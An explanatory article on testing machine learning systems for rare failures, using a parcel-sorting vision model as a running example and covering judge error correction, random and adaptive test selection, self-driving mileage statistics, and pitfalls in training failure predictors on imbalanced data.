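# Generating Rare Failure Cases for Testing Machine Learning Systems

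## What testing for rare failures is meant to find out

Testing a machine learning system means running it on a set of inputs and checking the outputs. If the system rarely fails, the tester has few failures to study or count. Software engineers, statisticians and the people who certify aircraft and self-driving cars have developed methods for this situation. Most involve choosing or constructing inputs that are more likely than usual to cause failures, then working out what those failures imply for ordinary use.

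Random testing produces few examples of a rare failure. Suppose a vision model at a parcel depot reads the label in a photograph of each parcel, and a conveyor belt then drops the parcel into the chute for its destination. The system picks the wrong chute for 1 parcel in 500, a failure rate of 0.2%. A tester who runs photographs of 5,000 randomly chosen parcels through it can expect about 10 failures (5,000 × 0.002), which is little evidence about what causes them. If three of the 10 parcels have crumpled labels, crumpling may confuse the model, or crumpled labels may be common in this depot and three turned up by chance.

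### Terms

The *system under test* is the trained model, or the larger system containing it, whose failures the tester is looking for. Where the tester draws this boundary affects what counts as a failure. If dirt on the lens blurs a label, the sorting system has failed, though the vision model may have done as well as anyone could with that picture. A *test input* is one case the system must handle, here one photograph. If the tester makes the photographs in a simulator, a test input is a short list of numbers giving the tilt of the label, the brightness of the lamps and the speed of the belt.

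The *operating distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. In the depot, most parcels are cardboard boxes with a nearly straight label, and perhaps 1% come in shiny plastic wrap. Software engineers also call this distribution the operational profile. It may differ from the data a developer already has, and it may change after release (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*). The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from the operating distribution, so the same model can have a different failure rate in a depot that handles more shiny parcels.

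*Uniform sampling* draws each input parameter evenly from its allowed range, regardless of how often each value occurs in real use. If label tilt may run from 0 to 90 degrees, about half the simulated labels will tilt by more than 45 degrees, though hardly any real labels do. The advantage is that the tester needs to know only the ranges. The share of failures in such a sample can be far from the failure rate in real use, though the two are easy to confuse.

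A *graded score* measures how close a test came to failing, not just whether it failed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of miss distance, the closest that two vehicles or aircraft come to each other during a simulated encounter. In the depot, the tester can subtract the model's score for the highest-scoring wrong chute from its score for the correct chute. A result of 0.9 is a comfortable pass, 0.02 is a near miss, and anything below zero is a failure. Near misses are useful because there are usually more of them than failures.

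A *failure predictor* is a model trained on past test results to predict whether a new input will make the system fail. At the depot, it would take a new photograph and return, say, a 3% chance that the parcel will go to the wrong chute. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) define theirs as a probability because their systems, a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, may crash or fall on one run but not on another from the same starting position. The parcel model always gives the same output for the same photograph, so the 3% reflects only what the predictor has not learned.

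### When the judge is wrong

Testing needs a judge, whether a person or something else, to decide which tests failed. Software engineers call this judge a test oracle. Corso and colleagues count any violation of a written specification as a failure, such as the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A program can check that rule on a simulated flight with little room for dispute. The depot's judge can be wrong because it compares the chute with the shipping record, and shipping records contain mistakes. For free-text answers, the judge is often another language model.

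A judge with a very low error rate can still do a lot of damage when failures are rare. Suppose the depot's judge catches every real failure but also fails 0.2% of correctly sorted parcels. Out of 4,990 good results it rejects about 10. The tester now has 20 reported failures, half of them false, and a measured failure rate of 0.4%. In general, if *p* is the true failure rate, *r* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of good results that it wrongly fails, the measured rate is

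measured rate = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term is close to *f* however good the system is. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, encountered this problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site where a language model labels samples of what users saw. With 0.1% of views going to forbidden content and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the detections are false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while setting a minimum for how many violations the labeller catches.

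Rearranging the equation gives the true rate, *p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language-model judges. They estimate the judge's two error rates from a set of answers that humans have also labelled, and widen the final interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. This works well enough for an accuracy of 60% or 80%, but it is less reliable for rare failures because *f* is also the rate of a rare event. A tester who rechecks 1,000 good parcels will find about two wrongful rejections. If only one turns up, the estimate of *f* is 0.1%, and the corrected failure rate is 0.3% instead of the true 0.2%.

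Looking at all 20 reported failures usually takes less effort. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review of all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong image classifier made on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A panel of five found that in 298 of them the classifier was right, the case was unclear, or the original label was wrong. The panel rated about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong.

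Real failures can be mixed in with false ones, and people who know about the false ones tend to dismiss the rest. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned fifteen question sets that the field regarded as solved. In most of them, more than half of the models' failures came from bad questions or bad answer keys. Even after the cleaning, models of early 2025 still failed on simple questions. On one type of question, which asked for the later of two events, several models gave the earlier one more than 85% of the time.

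Judges also miss failures, and inspecting the failures they report cannot reveal these misses, because the inspector never sees the cases that the judge passed. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found 38 that reported checks too weak to catch faults and 11 that reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour, though how often researchers report a problem is only a rough guide to how often it occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how many false alarms one assumes. If it reports none, this correction cannot help, and humans have to check the cases it passed.

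The largest error of this kind in recent work came from scoring runs against the wrong database state. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a benchmark in which software agents carry out customer requests by changing a database. The scoring function resets the database and runs the model solution to find the correct final state, but does not restore the agent's own result afterwards. Chen's test program scored each run a second time after it had ended, and so compared the model solution with itself. Over 4,320 runs, the apparent failure rate was 5.7%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, it rose to 34.5%, and a different agent ranked first. Two of Chen's checks take very little effort and would suit the depot too. One gives the judge a run that accomplishes nothing, which it must fail, and the other gives it a known correct solution,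 which it must pass.

### Three different aims

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, use the term "failure set" for all the inputs on which a program fails. A tester may want to find at least one member of this set, to prove that the system can fail and to have a case to debug. A tester may also want to learn which inputs belong to the set, so that developers can repair the system or operators can keep it away from those inputs. A third possible aim is to estimate the failure rate, which is the share of the operating distribution that falls inside the set. Developers usually need this estimate to decide whether to release the system or which version to prefer.

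Corso and colleagues divide the work a little differently, into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, look for readable rules that describe when a system fails and when it does not.

A set of tests can serve one of these aims well and another badly. Suppose that the depot's shiny parcels make up 1% of the traffic and fail 10% of the time. They then account for half of the overall 0.2% failure rate, and ordinary parcels account for the other half. A tester who suspects the shiny wrap photographs 100 shiny parcels and gets about 10 failures. This is a very good way to find a failure, since the chance of seeing at least one is above 99.99%, compared with 18% for 100 parcels picked at random. But as an estimate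 of the overall failure rate, the result is fifty times too high. The tester can multiply it by the shiny parcels' 1% share of the traffic to get 0.1%, but that still leaves out the half of failures that come from ordinary parcels, which can't be estimated from these results because no ordinary parcels were tested. The set is also of limited use for learning which inputs fail. It may show that glare across the postcode is worse than glare elsewhere, but without ordinary parcels for comparison, it cannot show that shiny parcels fail more often than others.

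Uesato and colleagues state that if the tester knew the failure probability of every starting position, the quickest way to get one failure would be to run the worst position repeatedly until the system failed. That search would test only one starting position. Real search methods have a milder form of the same defect. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

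There is an older argument about whether searching for failures is the best way to improve a system. Frankl and colleagues contrast debug testing, which searches for failures, with operational testing, which runs the software on the inputs it will meet in use and records any failures that occur. They construct cases in which the method that finds more failures produces the less reliable program, because the failures it finds are trivial and almost never occur in use, as well as cases with the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each take some 5,000 years of running to cause a failure, and argue that a test budget is better spent elsewhere. The argument against searching for rare failures is persuasive if all failures are equally serious, which Frankl and colleagues openly assume. In the depot's failure rate,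 a lost birthday card counts as much as a lost box of insulin. When one kind of failure is much worse than the others, it may deserve its own search, however rare it is, and its own failure rate.

The aims are compatible to some extent. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability also serves the other aims, because the tester has to map where failures lie and can then take individual failures from the map. This is right in principle, but the map has to be very accurate. A failure predictor that is correct for 99% of parcels is wrong for 1%, which is five times the whole failure rate. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) is more encouraging in practice. Its selection method for image classifiers found 5 to 30 times as many failures as earlier sampling methods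 with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. It could do both because it kept track of how likely it was to select each test.

### The order of work

The tester starts with a random reference sample from the operating distribution. This is the only set of tests that doesn't depend on a theory about where failures lie, so no other set can show that the theory is wrong. The sample also supplies passes from ordinary inputs, which the 100 shiny parcels lacked. Guerriero and colleagues pick their first test at random, then about one in five of the rest, in case the clues they follow don't lead to failures. When Dobi and colleagues set up a measurement for a new policy at Pinterest, they run a pilot for a few days with and without targeting and compare the results.

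Testers should next inspect the reported failures, before searching for similar cases. If half of the depot's 20 reported failures are errors in the shipping records, much of that search will go toward parcels with bad records.

After removing the false failures, the tester can target new tests at the kinds of input that seem to fail. These new tests need to be checked for validity, because a simulator pushed towards failure will eventually produce something impossible, such as a label facing away from the camera, and failing on that does not show a fault in the system. A tester who only wants failures to debug can stop there.

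To estimate a failure rate, the tester must also correct for the targeting, so that an input tested fifty times more often than it occurs in real use counts for a fiftieth as much. The tester can then compare the corrected estimate with the rate observed in the reference sample. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the likely causes are a mistaken assumption about the operating distribution or a kind of failure that the targeted tests never reached. With only ten failures in the reference sample, though, chance could explain a large difference.

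## How many failures random testing finds

A system that fails on a share *p* of inputs passes a single random test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tester draws each test independently, the probabilities multiply:

chance of no failure in *n* tests = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At the parcel depot, *p* is 0.002. A tester who runs 500 photographs gets one failure on average, but has a 37% chance of getting none (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the chance of seeing none must be 5%, which requires *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) tests. Because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, this is about 3/*p*. For the depot, the approximation gives 1,500 tests and the full formula 1,497. For the simulated humanoid of Uesato and colleagues, which falls about once in 110,000 runs, the approximation gives 330,000 runs, more than the 300,000 used to train it.

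### Precision

One failure is enough to start debugging, but an estimate of the failure rate takes many. To see how many, score each test 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The scores have mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* expresses that error as a share of the failure rate itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

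Here *np* is the expected number of failures. When failures are rare, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, so the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of that number, regardless of how many tests pass. With 5,000 tests and 10 expected failures, the relative error is 32%. If a tester sees exactly 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.10% to 0.37%. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 49,900 tests and about 100 failures. If the developers then halve the failure rate, the tester needs 99,900 tests to measure the new rate with the same relative error.

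### A run without failures

Suppose the tester runs 500 photographs and sees no failure. A run like this would happen 5% of the time if the failure rate were 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%, and less often if the rate were higher. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6%, which is three times the true rate. Here, 95% confidence means that a tester who always sets bounds this way will set one too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular model's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%, because that probability also depends on how good the model was likely to be before anyone tested it.

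The bound also holds only under conditions that are easy to break. If all 500 photographs come from one afternoon, they may share the same light and the same large customer's labels, and would then provide much less evidence than 500 independent tests. If the model fails test 400 and the developers retrain it, the 399 earlier passes don't count for the retrained model, and the count restarts from zero. If the judge catches only a fifth of real failures, the bound rises fivefold, to 3%.

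A test run with no failures also doesn't show that the system is reliable on any particular kind of input. For example, about five of every 500 random parcels have shiny wrap. Shiny parcels fail 10% of the time, but there is a 59% chance that all five will pass.

### Why failures fill so little of the space

Many failures occur only when several conditions hold at once. Suppose the depot's simulator varies the label's tilt, the brightness of the lamps, the speed of the belt and the angle of the camera, and the model fails only when each of the four lies in one particular tenth of its range. Under uniform sampling, the chance that a test meets all four conditions is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, so the tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding the failure. A fifth condition of the same kind raises this to about 300,000. A failure can be rare even if each range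 is wide. If it requires each of 13 parameters to be in a particular half of its range, it fills only 1/8,192 of the space. Adding any number of parameters that don't affect the failure leaves its probability unchanged.

These are shares of the simulator's space, and the same failure can be much rarer or much more common in real use. If the model fails on every label tilted by more than 81 degrees, a tenth of uniform tests will fail. Perhaps 1 label in 2,000 at the depot tilts that far, so uniform sampling overstates this failure's frequency by a factor of 200. Suppose instead that the model fails when the label tilts by less than 0.9 degrees and the lamps are at a brightness they pass through while warming up, because the light then reflects straight back into the camera. Each condition covers 1% of its range, so 1 uniform test in 10,000 will fail. If a tenth of real labels are that straight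 and 1% of photographs have that brightness, the failure affects 1 real parcel in 1,000, and uniform sampling understates its frequency by a factor of 10.

Testers use the operating distribution to assess reliability and often use uniform sampling for debugging. Chen, Kuo and Liu point out in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that testers generally choose neither distribution for its ability to find failures.

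### Spreading the tests out

Random tests clump together by chance and leave gaps. Adaptive random testing is meant to fill those gaps. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) starts from the observation that the inputs on which a faulty numerical program fails tend to lie next to each other, in blocks or strips. If a test has passed, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be farther away.

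In the original version of the method, the tester draws a few random candidates, measures how far each lies from the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. Suppose the depot's simulator has passed tests at tilts of 10, 40 and 80 degrees, and the random candidates are 15, 30 and 62. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 5, 10 and 18 degrees, so the tester runs 62 and discards the others. On 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, the method usually took 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure.

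Stratified sampling spreads tests across groups of inputs rather than by distance. A hundred random parcels include no shiny one 37% of the time, but a tester who stratifies by wrapping can guarantee one shiny parcel and 99 ordinary ones. Chen, Tse and Yu call giving each group tests in proportion to its size the proportional sampling strategy. It never lowers the chance of finding a failure, because the average of ln(1 − *p*) over the groups cannot exceed its value at the overall failure rate. The gain can be small, though. Shiny parcels fail about 100 times as often as ordinary ones, yet stratifying by wrapping saves only about 5% of the tests needed for a given precision, because most of the uncertainty is about which parcels fail within each group. Testing more shiny parcels than their proportional share would save more, but the tester would then need importance weights to correct for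 the extra ones.

Combinatorial coverage means running every combination of a few parameters' values at least once. With three conditions that each take two values there are eight possible tests, but four are enough to cover every *pair* of values:

| Test | Wrap | Lamps | Belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cardboard | bright | slow |
| 2 | cardboard | dim | fast |
| 3 | shiny | bright | fast |
| 4 | shiny | dim | slow |

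If shiny wrap under dim lamps always fails, test 4 will reveal it. If the failure also needs a fast belt, none of the four will. The same thing happens when each of the four parameters is divided into tenths. A well-chosen set of 100 tests covers every pair of tenths, so it is certain to catch a failure that always occurs when two parameters lie in particular tenths. 100 random tests would catch that failure only 63% of the time. For the failure that needs all four parameters, the well-chosen set covers only 100 of the 10,000 combinations, so its chance of catching the failure is 1%, the same as for random tests. Pairwise coverage is efficient when two conditions are enough to cause the failure, but the tester seldom knows in advance whether they are.

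Without information about where failures lie, no strategy, including even spacing, can more than halve the average number of tests that random testing needs to find the first failure. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) proves this for failures that form a single block, even if the tester knows the block's size, shape and orientation but not its location. If the block fills a share *p* of the space, each test can check at most a share *p* of its possible positions, so checking them all takes at least 1/*p* tests. A perfect grid hits the block after about half that many on average. Random tests need 1/*p* on average because they sometimes check the same positions twice. For a block that fills 1/500 of the space, the grid needs about 250 tests on average and random testing needs 500. According to Chen and colleagues, the limit also holds for several separate blocks.

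Most of this saving comes late in testing. After 50 tests, the perfect grid has a 10% chance of having hit the block, and random testing has a 9.5% chance. After 500 tests, the chances are 100% and 63%. With rare failures, the test budget is normally far too small to cover the space, so spacing the tests evenly makes almost no difference.

This may explain part of what Arcuri and Briand (2011) found in *Adaptive random testing*, the largest trial of the method up to that time, with 3,727 deliberately altered programs and nearly ten trillion tests. For a small test set of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. They objected mainly to the time spent calculating distances. *SWFC-ART* (2021) notes that in the standard version this time grows with the square of the number of tests. Choosing each of 5,000 tests from ten candidates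 requires about 125 million distance calculations. The time this takes is a serious drawback when the program under test runs in microseconds, but trivial when each test is a minute of simulated driving. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, therefore recommend the method when choosing a test takes much less time than running it.

The choice of distance is a bigger obstacle for image classifiers and language models. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and moving a parcel slightly on the belt changes most of them without making the label any harder to read. Huang and colleagues give an example with strings, in which a program checks dates. By common measures of string distance, 2019-01-31 is closer to the invalid 2019-01-3X than to the valid 1998-12-24, though the program should treat the two valid dates alike. They also report that the method works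 best with few parameters and a small number of compact failure regions, and that in other conditions it can do worse than random testing.

### Road testing

The best-known use of this arithmetic is for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as one test and calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

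That assumes a fleet that kills nobody. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that it is safer than human drivers is harder still if the difference is modest. With *h* for the human rate and *a* for the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock use

miles needed = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))².

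The two constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so proving a small improvement takes a very large sample. By this formula, the depot would need about 62,000 photographs to show that a new model with a failure rate of 0.16% is better than the old one, which fails 0.2% of the time.

| Miles needed to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
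|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| an improvement of 20% on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human benchmark has changed little since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles from 2014 onwards.

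Waymo (2026), on its *Waymo Safety Impact* page, reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five American cities through June 2026. This is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but less than every figure for deaths.

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver on similar streets. Over the same distance, that driver would have had about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury, and Waymo's cars had about 180. For crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, the figures are about 440 and 80. Waymo's cars have also driven far enough to show a difference in injury crashes involving pedestrians (93 expected, 7 observed), cyclists (65 and 9) and motorcyclists (43 and 8).

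Even crashes with a serious injury or a death, taken together, now show a clear difference, with about 58 expected and 3 observed. Detecting a difference depends as much on the size of the reduction as on the mileage. If Waymo's cars were only 20% safer than human drivers, they would have had about 46 such crashes, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 46 and 58 more than 5% of the time.

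Waymo acknowledges that its fleet still hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. At the national rate, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths. The zero-failure calculation no longer applies, because the fleet has been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. These calculations count deaths regardless of who was to blame. With one death counted, the fleet would need to reach about 435 million miles without a second to support the claim that 275 million miles without any deaths would have supported.

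It is also unclear whether Waymo does better than human drivers on some rarer kinds of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have 9 or fewer about one time in six. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles.

Driving more miles reduces random error but does not correct an unfair comparison with human drivers. Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. The Insurance Institute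 for Highway Safety provides some independent support in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It made its own selection of crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, and found 68% fewer of them than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, along with 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin it found 4% more crashes, but the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

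Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving before release, still holds. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. Waymo's total mileage also combines many versions of the software, and the newest version always has the fewest miles.

### Why keep a random sample

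Targeted tests can miss whole kinds of failure, which is a reason not to spend the whole testing budget on them, even though random testing finds few failures. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, learn where to look from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, and they acknowledge that this is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

A random sample can put an upper limit on how common the failures missed by the search are. Suppose the depot's targeted tests turn up three kinds of failure, and all 10 failures in the reference sample of 5,000 belong to one of the three. Since the sample contains no failure of any other kind, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that all the undiscovered kinds together affect fewer than 0.06% of parcels. The tester has to write down the three descriptions before looking at the sample, because it is easy to stretch them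 afterwards to cover all 10 failures.

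## How a shortage of failures misleads a learned failure predictor

After running 5,000 parcels, the depot's tester has 4,990 passes and 10 failures. The tester could train a failure predictor on these results, then use it to choose the next tests or to send doubtful parcels to a person. A predictor trained in the usual way will probably be poor. Researchers usually blame *class imbalance*, where one outcome is far rarer than the other in the training set. Here, passes outnumber failures 499 to 1.

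The ratio of failures to non-failures explains only part of the problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on rebalancing training data, lists other causes, including noisy examples, overlap between the classes and a lack of rare cases. For a failure predictor, four problems need separate treatment: a badly placed cut-off, too few failures to learn from, failures that come from only one part of the failure region, and erratic training.

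### Where to put the cut-off

A predictor that passes every parcel is right 99.8% of the time and never finds a failure. Trained models can be less accurate than a predictor that always gives the more common answer. Intharah and colleagues describe a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while such a predictor was 97.68% accurate.

Software commonly uses a 50% threshold to turn a predicted probability into a yes or no. That threshold is far too high for rare failures, even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a predictor uses only the parcel's wrapping. The correct probabilities of failure are then 10% for shiny parcels and 0.1% for ordinary ones. Both are well below 50%, so the predictor flags nothing, even though it is useful to know that shiny parcels are 100 times as likely to cause a failure.

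In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found that when 1% of simulated patients had the condition, models with a 50% risk cut-off typically identified none of them. On real data about ovarian tumours, a fifth of which were malignant, a 50% cut-off caught 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the cut-off to 19% raised that share to about 70%, but the share of benign tumours correctly identified as benign fell from 96% to about 75%. Rebalancing the training data had much the same effect on these figures, but lowering the cut-off requires no retraining.

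The right cut-off depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose an extra check costs 20 cents and always prevents the error, and a wrongly sorted parcel costs $10. A check is then worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 2%, because 2% of $10 is 20 cents. At that cut-off, the wrapping predictor flags all 50 shiny parcels in 5,000. The checks cost $10 and prevent about five failures, which would have cost $50. But this calculation relies on the probabilities being roughly right, and ten failures are seldom enough to estimate them that accurately.

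### Too few failures to learn from

An image network may reduce each photograph to 1,000 numbers, and the predictor must find which of them distinguish failures from passes. For a number unrelated to failure, each failed photograph is equally likely to have a value above or below the median. With ten failures, the chance that all ten are on the same side is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. Among 1,000 unrelated numbers, about two will therefore separate the failures this way by chance, and nothing in the training set distinguishes them from a real cause.

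Statisticians' rule of thumb for logistic regression, a common and simple kind of predictor, is 10 to 20 rare events per variable. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the figure rises to as many as 50 if the analyst also uses the data to choose the variables, and that the total sample size matters too. By the rule of thumb, the depot's ten failures can support one variable at most. A predictor that used the simulator's four settings would need 40 to 80 failures, which would take 20,000 to 40,000 random tests.

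Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum *s*, and converts this to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). When events are rare, it tends to underestimate their probability. King and Zeng (2001) explain why in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, using a single variable, which at the depot could be glare. The 4,990 passes show very precisely how much glare a label can have and still be readable. The ten failures give a poor estimate of the least glare that can cause a failure, because the least glare among only ten failures is almost always above that minimum. The model therefore places the boundary between passes and failures too far towards strong glare and underestimates the probability of failure at moderate glare.

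For a model with one variable whose weight is already known, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the constant, with *n* tests and failure rate *p*:

bias ≈ (*p* − 0.5) / (*np*(1 − *p*)).

With 10 failures in 5,000 tests, the bias is about −0.05, which lowers a probability of 0.2% to 0.19%. With one failure in 500 tests, it is about −0.5, which lowers 0.2% to 0.12%. So at the depot the bias is much smaller than the random error, though it grows as the tester adds variables.

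King and Zeng describe another cause of low probabilities. Software normally calculates the probability from the single best estimate of the weights, without accounting for their uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate for a parcel is 0.2%, but *s* could easily be 1 higher or 1 lower. The higher value gives 0.54% and the lower one 0.07%, which average 0.31%. Averaging over the plausible weights, as King and Zeng recommend, therefore raises the estimate.

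The predictor cannot underestimate the risk for every parcel, because ordinary logistic regression makes the average prediction on its training set equal the observed failure rate (*Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, 2021). In that paper's simulations, small probabilities came out too small and large ones too large. At the depot, the predictor would understate the risk for parcels that look safe and overstate it for those that look dangerous.

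Kuh and colleagues encountered a less predictable error in a survey of Covid antibodies in Melbourne, where 77 of 4,799 blood samples tested positive. Their estimate of how many residents had antibodies kept falling as they added variables such as postcode to their model. They considered rare-events bias, but traced the fall to their initial assumptions about the weights. These assumptions looked weak, but they had more influence as the model grew, and made it treat more of the positive results as false alarms.

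### Failures from one corner

The ten failures may also be unrepresentative. Suppose depot staff find out about a failure only when a customer complains, and customers complain about lost boxes but rarely about lost catalogues. The tester has delivery records for the catalogues that arrived and leaves out any catalogue without one. The training set then contains thousands of correctly sorted catalogues and almost no failed ones, so the predictor learns to predict that catalogues will be sorted correctly.

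Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give this problem its name. For any kind of input, they show that

observed odds of failure = true odds × (share of failures recorded / share of passes recorded).

If catalogues fail 1% of the time and only a tenth of those failures are on record, they appear to fail about 0.1% of the time. A single correction would fix the odds for every kind of parcel only if the depot missed the same share of failures for each. Hosseininasab and Shugan also prove that one cannot detect the problem from the training data alone, because a kind of parcel with few recorded failures may be safe or badly recorded.

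A tester can cause a similar distortion by adding the results of a failure search to a random sample. If the search has found 200 variations on one failure, the predictor will learn that failure well and predict that the rest of the space is safe.

To measure the damage, Hosseininasab and Shugan took eight standard data sets with two classes of similar size and trained five types of classifier on each. They deleted 95% of one class from the training data, mostly cases with low values of one randomly chosen variable, and left the test data intact. The table gives the average F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of rare cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

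| Training data and method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| full data | 95.2 |
| damaged data, no correction | 33.6 |
| damaged data, SMOTE (adds artificial rare cases) | 45.4 |
| damaged data, class weights (rare cases count for more) | 46.0 |
| damaged data, many classifiers on random subsets of the common class | 57.1 |
| damaged data, Hosseininasab and Shugan's method | 67.8 |

Their method divides the data into regions and trains a classifier for each, using the common cases from that region and all the rare cases. It then averages the classifiers' predictions. Using random subsets, without trying to find the affected regions, gives about two thirds of the same improvement. When the experimenters deleted cases evenly instead, the standard remedies did slightly better than their method.

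Test data with the same gaps as the training data would have hidden the problem. In the regions with few deletions, classifiers trained on the damaged data scored higher than those trained on the full data. The deletions were artificial, and no one knows how common such gaps are in practice. At the depot, the safest precaution is to follow every parcel in the random reference sample to its chute, whether or not anyone complains.

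### Erratic training

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how to change the network's parameters to reduce the error, and adjusts the parameters by the average. This average estimates the *gradient*, which is the average over all the data. A random batch of 100 depot results has an 82% chance of containing no failure. Most steps therefore push the predictor towards predicting that every case will pass, and an occasional batch with a failure pushes it sharply the other way.

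Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use the term "curse of rarity" for the difficulty of learning from data in which the informative events are extremely rare. They compare two estimates of the gradient from the same random examples. One uses every example, and the other sets the contribution of all the common events to zero. Their theorem assumes that common events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared gradient is on average the same size for rare and common events. If *Y* is one component of the gradient from a single example, *μ* its mean and *p* the share of rare events, then the variances per example are

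all examples: E[*Y*²] − *μ*²

rare events only: *p*E[*Y*²] − *μ*² ≤ *p*(E[*Y*²] − *μ*²).

Both estimates have the same mean, but the variance of the estimate that uses all the data is at least 1/*p* times as large, or at least 500 times at a failure rate of 0.2%. Liu and Feng say that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold drop in *p* makes the variance at least ten times larger.

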